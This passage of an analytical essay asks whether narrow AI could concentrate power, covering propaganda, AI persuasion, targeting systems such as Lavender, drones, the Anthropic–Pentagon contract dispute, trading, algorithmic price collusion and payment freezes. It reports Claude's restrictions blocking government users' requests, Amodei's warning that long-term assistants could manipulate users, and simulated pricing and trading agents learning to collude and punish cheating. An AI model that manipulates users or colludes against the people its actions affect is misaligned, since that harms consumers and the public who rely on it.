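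Fidesz had campaigned on the danger of war, but *Orbán’s Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* (Demeny and Krekó, 2026) reports that the share of Hungarians who perceived a threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. TISZA talked about prices, public services and corruption, which voters could judge from their own lives, much as the informational model predicts. Magyar also warned his supporters to expect smears, so they recognised the attacks. Fidesz's leaders, surrounded by media they controlled, failed to see how popular TISZA had become because, like Yang's censorship model, they had learned from information that their own controls had distorted.

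Orbán's near-control of the media clearly got his government's message to voters, and it may have helped him win several elections. It did not stop voters from noticing prices or discounting a source they knew well. It also fell well short of a monopoly. Magyar could fill social media with videos and visit more than 700 towns and villages, and the authorities counted the votes and accepted the result. A government that deleted his videos, demoted any it missed and detained his organisers would also have removed the competing messages. Citizens might still have doubted the official news, but they would have found it harder to learn how many others did.

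### An assistant that knows its user for years

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that much stronger persuasion is possible. He writes that AI that is part of people's daily lives for months or years could be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology". He says a ruler could use it to keep people loyal despite repression that most populations would otherwise resist, and AI companies could use it on their own users.

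He is describing what he calls powerful AI, which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. To influence a person this way, the assistant would have to remember what she had told it, predict how she would react to an argument, plan over months which ideas to introduce, and notice whether they were working. It would also have to be useful enough for her to keep consulting it about her health, her job and her children. Generality matters most here, because a program that could only discuss politics would get little of her time. Feed-ranking software already learns a user's tastes over years and tests what holds her attention, but it cannot persuade her to drop an objection.

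So far, experiments provide little evidence that knowing about a person makes AI much more persuasive. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases nine further facts such as age and political party. Personalisation increased the persuasive effect by 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point. But the models had only a handful of facts and a nine-minute conversation, so the study is a poor test of how persuasive an assistant could be after years of talking with someone and learning about them.

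The claim depends heavily on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research. If each conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of any shift survives for a month, roughly as in the 2025 study, the total shift from one conversation a month would level off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. With one a week and the same rate of fading, it would level off at about 49. Both figures assume that the fiftieth conversation on a subject works as well as the first, which is unlikely. However, participants in the experiments had no history with the AI, and people may be more open to an AI adviser they have trusted for years.

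Only the single-task ban would eliminate AI assistants, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. Users who suspect their chatbot of steering them can compare its answers with those of another company's chatbot, unless their government permits only one.

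## Targeting systems and autonomous weapons

A ruler who fails to persuade the public can still use force if enough people will carry it out for him. Narrow AI could reduce how many people he needs in two ways. A targeting system proposes whom or what to attack and leaves the attack to people, while an autonomous weapon needs nobody once activated. Armies developed both to destroy enemies in war, but a ruler at home also has to control the streets, guard ministries and keep people working.

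### From a sensor to a strike

An attack has five steps: collecting sensor data, classifying what the sensors detected, choosing a target, approving the attack and striking. The table shows who or what usually does each step.

| Step | Targeting system | Drone with automatic final approach | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Phone intercepts, cameras, records | Drone's camera | Drone's camera |
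| Classifying | Software scores people or buildings | Pilot recognises a vehicle on the screen | Software matches the image to a type of target |
| Choosing | Software proposes, an officer selects | Pilot marks the vehicle | Software chooses within limits set before launch |
| Approving | Officer | Pilot or commander | Commander, before launch only |
| Striking | Aircrew or gunners | Software steers the last stretch | Software |

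A person still decides whether to launch an autonomous weapon, where it may search and what it may attack, but doesn't see the particular target and cannot reconsider attacking it.

Human approval varies in quality. An officer may spend a day comparing the evidence with other intelligence, or press a button because the software has usually been right.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed account of a targeting system in use is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, a 2024 investigation for which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described software called Lavender that looked for members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, Lavender marked as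 many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were linked to the armed groups. It then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Another system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a target came home, often to his family. These homes were easier to bomb than military positions, so even a strike on a correctly identified militant could also kill his children.

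One officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days. If each name took a full working day to check, 100 officers would need more than a year. A 10% error rate would put about 3,700 people on the list wrongly, and checking the target's sex would remove hardly any of them.

That error rate would be much harder to achieve in a search for political organisers. Gaza had about 2.2 million people, so 3,700 false positives would be less than 0.2% of the residents who were not militants. In the earlier example of a country with 100 million people and 10,000 organisers, a system with the same false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 170,000 people. Even if it caught 90% of the organisers, they would make up only 5% of its list. Lavender's 90% accuracy figure also depends on who counts as a member of an armed group. According to the investigation, the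 system sometimes flagged police officers, civil-defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies much of this account. In its reply to the Guardian, which had received the same testimony, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. The IDF said it used no AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It also said its rules required analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. In the reply, the IDF gave no figures for the number of names, errors or review times.

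The Israeli army may have required an independent check and some officers may still have completed it in 20 seconds, so the army's description of its rules does not show what officers did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the tools appear to have been used more for speed than for accuracy, but says that outsiders cannot fully test the reports without access to the systems.

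The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings and other structures as targets. It produced dozens of targets in a day, according to Common Dreams, and The Conversation cites a report that it did so "almost automatically". Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the army had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza and could now find 100 a day. The software therefore replaced much of the work of finding targets. The army still needed pilots, armourers and aircraft mechanics, and it needed more of their time because there were more targets. A system that only scores people or buildings would remain legal under all three bans on general AI.

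### What drones in Ukraine do alone

Drones account for more than 95% of battlefield strikes in Ukraine, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov (quoted in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, Thomas, 2026). The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its camera. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of them in 2025, three times as many as in 2024.

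RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025) estimates that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot. Jamming is a major reason, because it drowns out the radio link just as the drone descends. Both armies now control some drones through a long optical fibre, which is immune to jamming, but these drones still need a pilot.

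Software can also keep a drone on target if its link to the pilot fails. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone then follows that patch of the image by itself. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025) reported that such guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%.

A higher success rate makes each drone crew more productive. A crew often has three or four people, including a pilot, someone who navigates or flies an observation drone, and a technician who prepares the explosives. Suppose a crew of four launches ten drones a day and an army wants 900 hits a day. With a 15% success rate, the army needs 600 crews, or 2,400 people. With a 75% success rate, it needs 120 crews, or 480 people. That is four-fifths fewer people, even though a person still chooses every target.

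*Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. Russian drones and cruise missiles can now navigate without satellites, and some designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. They run on widely available computers that cost about $100. Kryzhanivska also cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia attacked in daylight partly to calibrate its optical guidance, using civilians' footage to see what the drones had hit. The brief does not establish how often Russian drones choose their own targets.

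Ukraine is moving the same way. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI may be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

Defences have improved too. Ukraine's prime minister warned that Russia might launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type attack drones in November 2026 (Myronyshena, 2026). These are faster and harder to intercept than older models with propellers. By early December, Ukraine was shooting down 80% of them, according to its commander-in-chief (Fenbert, 2026). At that rate, if Russia launched 6,500 in a month, 1,300 would still get through.

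Ground robots mostly carry supplies. Ukraine's robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). They also evacuated the wounded, laid and cleared mines, and attacked Russian positions. FPV drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so robots make the most dangerous trips instead. Almost every Ukrainian brigade has had to create a company or battalion to run them.

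### Superhuman skill in a dogfight

A contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, shows how far a narrow system can surpass people at one part of fighting. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, eight teams built AI pilots for a simulated F-16 fighter. The winning AI, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced Air Force pilot in the simulator and won all five rounds.

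Heron had trained its software by reinforcement learning. The software fought billions of simulated rounds, and training made it more likely to repeat choices that led to victories. It became especially good at firing head-on as the two aircraft closed on each other, which leaves a fraction of a second to aim. Air Force training rules forbid that attack because the aircraft could collide, so the human pilot had little practice defending against it.

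The contest simplified the software's task by giving it the opponent's exact position, which real sensors cannot do, and by allowing only guns. Later, AI software flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in real dogfights against a crewed F-16. The safety pilots on board never had to take control, but the Air Force did not publish who won. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights between late 2022 and September 2023.

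An AI pilot of this kind could replace the person in the cockpit, but it cannot decide whether the other aircraft should be attacked. This limitation would be important in a coup, because both sides may fly the same F-16s and drive the same tanks. A vehicle recogniser that works at a front line, where almost everything on the far side is hostile, could not distinguish a loyal tank from a rebel one by its shape. Someone would have to specify which units had changed sides, and it is possible that nobody would know during a coup.

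### Holding a city is harder than bombing it

A government using force at home usually wants people to go back to work and buildings to stay intact, and killing is a poor way to achieve either. If it destroys a power station, it loses the electricity. It needs to arrest, search, question and threaten people, and to stop once they obey.

| Task at home | What machines can do in late 2026 | What people still do |
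|---|---|---|
| Destroy a known target | Most of the attack, sometimes all of it | Launch, supply, and usually choose the target |
| Watch a building | Detect intruders day and night | Decide who may enter and deal with false alarms |
| Hold a street | Block it or fire on anyone who approaches | Repair and reload the machines, search houses, question residents |
| Disperse a crowd | Film it, broadcast orders, drop tear gas | Judge how much force to use, make arrests, treat the injured |
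| Arrest a suspect | Find the suspect and follow them | Enter the home, restrain the suspect, guard the prison |

Existing cases show both the progress and the limits. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive mounted on a bomb-disposal robot that an officer was steering. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that Israel had installed turrets in the West Bank that use AI to track people and can fire tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. A soldier still decided when to fire. Ukrainian commanders have said that a remotely operated robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days, although it needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours. This comes closest to holding territory, but the robot only had to stop soldiers from advancing and did not have to let civilians pass.

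Remote control protects guards without reducing their number. Suppose a government wants to guard 500 buildings day and night with four robots at each. If every robot needs one operator at all times and an operator works 40 hours a week, the 2,000 robots need 8,400 operators, the same number that 2,000 ordinary guard posts would need. If the robots are autonomous enough for one person to supervise ten, the number falls to 840. If each robot also needs servicing every 48 hours, and a technician can service five a day, the government needs about 280 technicians working five-day weeks. It would then depend on about 1,100 people instead of 8,400, not counting those who supply spare parts and run the radio network.

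The people who remain would also be harder to replace. A government can train a new guard in weeks, but it may find few substitutes for someone who knows how to restore a failed control network, which raises that person's bargaining power, as selectorate theory predicts. A thousand robots may also depend on one software supplier or one type of imported battery, so they could all fail at once, which is unlikely with a thousand guards from different towns.

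### Would machines remove the soldier who refuses?

The case for fearing autonomous weapons at home is that they would obey orders that soldiers might refuse. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, and a ruler who expects refusal may not give the order. A soldier may have relatives in the crowd or fear being tried if the government falls, but neither concern would restrain a machine. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes AI replacing humans in military and other roles.

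The danger does not depend on general AI. A weapon that fires on any person inside a marked area needs only to detect people, which narrow software has done for years. It would kill indiscriminately, but a ruler who wants to clear a square by terror may not care. None of the three bans would forbid its software.

Autonomous weapons shift the opportunity to refuse orders from soldiers to the people who build and run the machines. Communications staff can stop a remotely controlled fleet by cutting the link, while a fully autonomous one can continue without them. But once the link is cut, the ruler cannot recall the autonomous fleet either, even if the general he was fighting has surrendered. Engineers can also sabotage the software before the weapons are used, but they may have to decide months earlier, before they know whom the government will use them against. A conscript facing a crowd,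 by contrast, knows what he has been told to do and can see whether the soldiers beside him are obeying.

The number of remaining staff therefore understates the change. Two hundred technicians could in principle stop a fleet of robots, just as 8,000 guards could abandon their posts, but they would have to recognise the danger in time. Many would be doing routine work that looks the same whether the robots protect a border or a dictator.

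### Cheap drones for the opposition

Drones may also arm a regime's opponents. An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars, and the $100 computers in Russia's autonomous weapons are available to almost anyone. A group that cannot afford an air force can now use drones to attack a convoy or a palace from several kilometres away.

Drones have already helped rebels. In Myanmar, resistance groups used commercial and home-made drones to help overrun army bases in late 2023. In Syria, drones supported the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, although much of his army had also stopped fighting. Attackers can concentrate on one important building, while a ruler has to protect them all. If defenders shoot down 80% of incoming drones and each interception is independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

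Governments, however, can buy jammers, control imports of motors and batteries, search workshops and fly far more drones than their opponents. Myanmar's junta responded with Chinese drones and jamming equipment and later recovered some of the territory it had lost. Autonomous guidance would help rebels defeat the jammers, but the police could use surveillance to find the people assembling the drones.

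Even when a ruler's opponents have equal technology, they may not restrain the ruler the way a reluctant army does. Soldiers who refuse to fire can end a confrontation with few deaths. Armed opponents can make it harder for a government to survive, but they also give it a reason to recruit, search homes and call its critics terrorists. Rebels, like the ruler, can use drones to kill officials but not to run a government. Cheap drones therefore make it harder to rule unchallenged, but they also make civil war easier.

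### Rules on autonomous weapons

No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them formally since 2017 in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The group was asked to work out the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. It works by consensus, so a single military power can block a text that nearly everyone else supports. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions do not bind states. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution calling for further talks, while Russia, North Korea and Belarus voted against it.

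The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, bans those that target people, and regulates the rest. The ban on targeting people would matter most to protesters, since a government has little use at home for a weapon that attacks only tanks or missiles. But an agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons might not protect them. The convention covers wars between states and, for countries that have accepted a 2001 amendment, civil wars. The amendment excludes riots and other disturbances short of armed conflict. Police could therefore use a weapon against a crowd even if their country had agreed not to use it in war, unless human-rights law or national law prohibited it.

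National policies leave commanders a good deal of discretion. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, but the directive does not require a person to approve each strike. China has supported a ban in principle but has defined the banned weapons so narrowly that few real designs would qualify. One of its criteria has been that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts.

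The United States and China may have gone slightly further in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Its meaning would depend on what counts as involvement, because even an officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds is involved in the decision.

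### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Private suppliers can also limit how governments use their AI. Anthropic let the US government use its Claude models for national security, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, but it refused.

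Hegseth then declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a category meant for products that someone might sabotage or manipulate. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts, started removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic sued in two courts in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views and had exceeded its legal powers.

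The courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the measures before her were "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude but forbade a wider campaign against Anthropic, such as telling military contractors not to do unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

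On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) that a 2018 procurement law allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model itself, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. The majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that Claude would not perform when needed. It rejected the claim of retaliation because, in its view, the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

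On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Whatever the courts decide, the Pentagon has shown that it can replace a supplier that refuses. By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Officials also described early use of other advanced models adapted for the military. In selectorate terms, Anthropic was a supporter with several possible replacements, so its refusal created some months of work for the government but gave the company little control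 over policy. The refusal would have had more effect if every leading developer had insisted on the same terms.

Targeting software also complicates the argument for banning general AI. A drone's target recogniser only classifies whether an image resembles a person or a tank, so it cannot distinguish a lawful order from one given in a coup. A general model that understands an order can sometimes decline it, and Anthropic trains Claude on principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. A ban that allowed only single-task AI would therefore leave only software that cannot refuse. However, a general model's refusals depend on its owner's commitment to them, and a government that controls the model's training can remove them.

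## Trading, pricing and control of payments

Cameras and weapons mostly strengthen people who already control a state, but narrow AI could also produce economic power. A trading system might earn enough money to buy influence anywhere, pricing software might let competing companies raise prices together, and control of payments might let a government cut off its opponents' money. In each case, the question is whether whoever controls the system could grow too powerful for anyone to check.

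### The Medallion fund

Medallion, a fund from the American firm Renaissance Technologies, is the best example of superhuman trading. The firm's founder, the mathematician and former code breaker Jim Simons, hired scientists instead of Wall Street veterans to search huge amounts of data for patterns that predict prices. Medallion returned almost 40% a year on average after fees from 1988 to 2023, according to Oster and Burton (2024) in *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds*. Its fees eventually rose to 5% of assets and 44% of profits. Up to 2018, it averaged 66% a year before fees and had no losing years, according to Whyte (2020) in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*.

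The fund makes millions of small bets and is right slightly more than half the time. Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the firm, reportedly told a friend that it was right 50.75% of the time. Over 100 independent bets of equal size, that advantage would be hard to notice, because luck typically changes the number of wins by five. Over a million such bets, the fund can expect 7,500 more wins than it would get by chance, while luck typically changes the total by only 500.

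Renaissance pays out Medallion's profits and has kept the fund at around $10 billion. If it had reinvested everything, $10 billion growing at 66% a year would have passed $100 trillion in 19 years. The firm stopped taking new money from clients in 1993 and removed outside investors in 2005, because Simons believed the algorithms would stop working if the fund grew too large. Its funds for outsiders follow different strategies and have much lower returns. In 2018, when Medallion gained 76%, two of them gained 8.5% and 3.2%.

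Renaissance also depends on its staff of about 300. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor whom Whyte interviewed, thinks the firm's methods have stayed secret partly because the work is so profitable that few people leave. A departing employee could take valuable knowledge to a competitor, so the firm has good reason to share its profits.

### Why a better trader cannot win all the money

A large order moves the price against the person placing it. A fund that wants a million shares splits the purchase into small orders over hours or days, but it still uses up the cheapest offers first and has to pay more for the rest. Traders estimate this market impact with the square-root rule:

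cost = Yσ√(Q/V)

The cost is the price move as a fraction of the share price. Q is the number of shares in the whole order, V is the total number traded in a day, and σ is the share's daily volatility, the typical size of its price move in a day. Y is a constant, usually close to 1. If an order is four times as large, the extra cost per share doubles, so the total extra cost is eight times as high.

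Suppose a system can predict a price rise of 0.5% in a share whose daily volatility is 2%, and Y is 1. The cost reaches 0.5%, and the advantage disappears, when √(Q/V) is 0.25, which means an order of 6.25% of daily volume. The most profitable order is smaller. If e is the predicted rise and f is the order's share of daily volume, the profit is

V × f × (e − σ√f).

This is highest when √f = 2e/(3σ), which means an order of about 2.8% of daily volume. The table shows the result for a share with $1 billion of daily trading.

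| Order as a share of daily volume | Cost | Profit per dollar traded | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.30% | $30,000 |
| 2.8% | 0.33% | 0.17% | $46,000 |
| 4% | 0.40% | 0.10% | $40,000 |
| 6.25% | 0.50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.63% | −0.13% | −$132,000 |

A better system could earn much more, since doubling the predicted rise makes the highest possible profit eight times as large, but it still could not win all the money. If a market traded $1 trillion of such shares a day, a system with a 0.5% advantage in every share would make about $12 billion a year, and one with a 1% advantage would make about $93 billion. Both figures are probably too high, because traders who kept losing to the system would trade less or copy its methods.

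The evidence for the rule is unusually strong for a law about human behaviour. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, studied every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. They measured how fast cost rises with order size in 2,299 sets of data, each covering one share in one of two periods. The average exponent was 0.489, close to the 0.5 of an exact square root, and the average Y was 0.84. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found the same pattern in Apple shares, but estimated Y at 0.69 before correcting for bias and 0.34 afterwards. The value of Y matters because halving it would quadruple the size of both the most profitable order and the break-even order.

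The example also simplifies what a trader pays. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) explains that the rule describes the average price change from the start to the end of an order. Someone who buys steadily pays less for the early shares, so the average cost is about two-thirds of that change. This would raise the break-even order to 14% of daily volume. But the trader also has to sell the shares, and if selling costs as much as buying, the break-even order falls to 3.5%.

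The rule is least reliable for the very large orders that someone trying to dominate a market would place. In *Co-impact*, Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018) examined 7.7 million orders from investors in American shares and found that the rule worked fairly well for orders between 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. Above 10%, the cost seemed to level off or even fall. They suspect this happened because investors buy more when a price is already falling, so the result may not mean that huge orders are cheap.

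Bucci and colleagues also found that prices respond to the combined flow of orders, whoever places them. If four funds with the same prediction each bought 2.8% of daily volume, they would buy 11% in total. The cost would then be 0.67%, and all four would lose money. Several equally good trading systems would therefore limit each other's profits, unless they learned to trade less.

The rule also assumes that the trader only predicts events. A government that reads companies' private messages, or decides which of them win contracts, could have an advantage far larger than 0.5%. It would still face rising costs, but its power would come mainly from controlling events. None of the three versions of a ban on general AI would forbid a narrow trading system, though Aguirre's rules would require registration and audits for one that traded on its own and outperformed experts.

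### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Two companies can make more money by both charging high prices than by competing, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Cartels solve this by agreeing on a price and punishing anyone who breaks the agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing software could learn to keep prices high without such an agreement.

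They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an estimated long-term value for every price it could charge in every situation, where a situation consists of the prices that both firms charged recently. Usually it picks the price with the highest value, but sometimes it tries another at random. After each round, it updates one entry in the table:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

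Here α controls how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profits. Suppose the old value is 100, the profit is 8, the best value in the next situation is 110, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.95. The new value is 90 + 0.1 × (8 + 104.5), or 101.25, so the program becomes slightly more likely to choose that price again.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. In their main two-firm experiment, the programs gained about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. At that rate, a firm that would earn $100 by competing and $150 in a cartel would earn about $142. The figure fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish cheating, although nobody had told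 them to collude and they could not communicate.

They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. 500,000 rounds would take about 1,370 years at one price change a day, and almost a year at one a minute. *Artificial Collusion*, a later critique, argues that such learning is too slow to matter to a real firm. It also objects that the simulated competitors are committed to using the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues had already acknowledged that the speed of learning was an open question, but noted that prices start to rise long before learning is complete.

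*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) studied a real market, German petrol stations, after advanced pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station altered its prices and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Stations with local competitors raised their margins by about 9% after adopting the software, while those without competitors did not. In places with only two stations, margins rose by 28% if both had adopted it and did not change if only one had. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn.

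This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the researchers inferred adoption from the same prices they were trying to explain. If a station makes 8 cents on each litre, a 28% increase in its margin adds only about 2 cents to the price.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that simulated AI traders can also learn to trade less than they would if they competed, which raises their profits. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 3,300 shares, the price rises to $106.67 and each makes about $11,100. If each buys only 2,500, the price rises to $105 and each makes $12,500. Other investors lose more, and the price stays further from what the share is worth.

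The study found two ways this could happen. In calm markets, the programs treated an unusual price move as a sign that someone had traded too much, and punished it by trading aggressively. In noisy markets, they could not detect cheating, but they learned to avoid large trades after a few unlucky losses and stopped testing whether those trades might be profitable. The study calls this second behavior "artificial stupidity". It raises profits even though no program has learned to collude. The results come from simulated markets, so they do not show how much of this happens on real exchanges.

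### The RealPage cases

Software can also align prices without learning to collude, if competitors buy it from the same supplier. RealPage, a Texas company, sells a program that recommends rents to landlords, a task that doesn't require general AI. The Justice Department alleged that sharing confidential data through the program helped landlords align their rents, and that RealPage used its large store of data to maintain a monopoly in rent-setting software. In a 2019 presentation to American regulators, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, Denicolò, Calvano and colleagues argued that software following fixed rules can collude only if someone designs it to, and so raises no really new problem for antitrust law.

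In November 2025, RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement. RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and any confidential data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. It would also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). The government was still defending the deal against criticism in May 2026 (Perlman, 2026). A document the Justice Department (2026) filed that July refers to the judgment as entered.

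Tenants recovered more through their own lawsuits. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Greystar, which manages over 820,000 homes, contributed $50 million, Multifamily Dive reported. That is about $61 per home, roughly what an extra $5 a month in rent would raise in a year, although much of the rent goes to the buildings' owners. Nine states also settled with LivCor, another landlord, for $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). But a group of states has argued that the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage does not end their own claims against the company, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

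The cases show that a narrow system can affect the rent a very large number of people pay. The company behind it, RealPage, was still subject to the courts, although tenants waited about four years for the settlements. It had limited power over its customers, who could reject its recommendations.

### Punishing people through their accounts

A government that controls payments can punish people without arresting them. An electronic payment passes through the payer's bank and the recipient's bank, and often through a card network or payment app. Each of these can check the names against a list and refuse the payment if it finds a match. The check is an ordinary database lookup, like the identity checks in China's Golden Shield Project. Narrow AI can help choose whom to put on the list, for example by finding people whose payments resemble donations to a protest.

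Democracies, like autocracies, have used this power. In February 2022, Canada's government invoked emergency powers against truckers who were blocking the centre of Ottawa. Banks froze about 280 accounts, containing about C$8 million, without court orders, but police still had to clear the streets. In January 2024, a federal judge ruled that the government had acted unreasonably and that the freezes had violated the constitution. In November 2020, Nigeria's central bank obtained a court order to freeze 20 accounts linked to protests against police brutality.

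In June 2021, Hong Kong's government froze HK$18 million that belonged to companies linked to Apple Daily, a newspaper critical of Beijing. The paper could no longer pay its staff and closed a week later. Police had also raided the newsroom and arrested senior editors, so the freeze was not the only cause of the closure.

Control of payments can extend beyond a country's borders when foreigners depend on its companies. In August 2025, the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who had helped authorise an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. He told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that he had trouble using bank cards even in Europe.

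Chinese officials have applied such restrictions on a much larger scale. The government said that by mid-2019 it had blocked almost 27 million attempts by blacklisted people to buy plane tickets. Most of these people had failed to obey court judgments, usually by not paying a debt. But the journalist Liu Hu, who had accused officials of corruption, was also unable to buy a ticket after he lost a defamation case.

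Freezing an account burdens a regime less than detaining someone, because it needs no cell or guard and can be reversed in seconds. The threshold formula for arrests therefore implies that a regime can freeze accounts on weaker suspicion. If a wrongful freeze burdens the regime a tenth as much as a wrongful detention, a regime that detains people at a 1% chance of being an organiser would freeze their accounts at about 0.1%.

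Restricting credit is a less visible way to punish critics. A builder who pays his workers before his customers pay him may depend on an overdraft. If the bank's scoring software counts criticism of the government as a financial risk, he may lose the overdraft and never find out why. Nobody has to order the punishment in his particular case, so no official has an obvious opportunity to refuse.

These methods need few helpers, because a handful of officials can send a list to the banks, and the clerks who handle it may know nothing about the people on it. In China, Alipay and WeChat Pay handle most mobile payments, so the government has few companies to instruct. Freezing accounts works less well where people use cash or can borrow from relatives. Frequent freezes may also frighten people who have done nothing wrong into withdrawing their savings, which could endanger the banks. A government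 therefore risks less by freezing the accounts of a few hundred organisers than those of a million suspects.

### Turning wealth into political power

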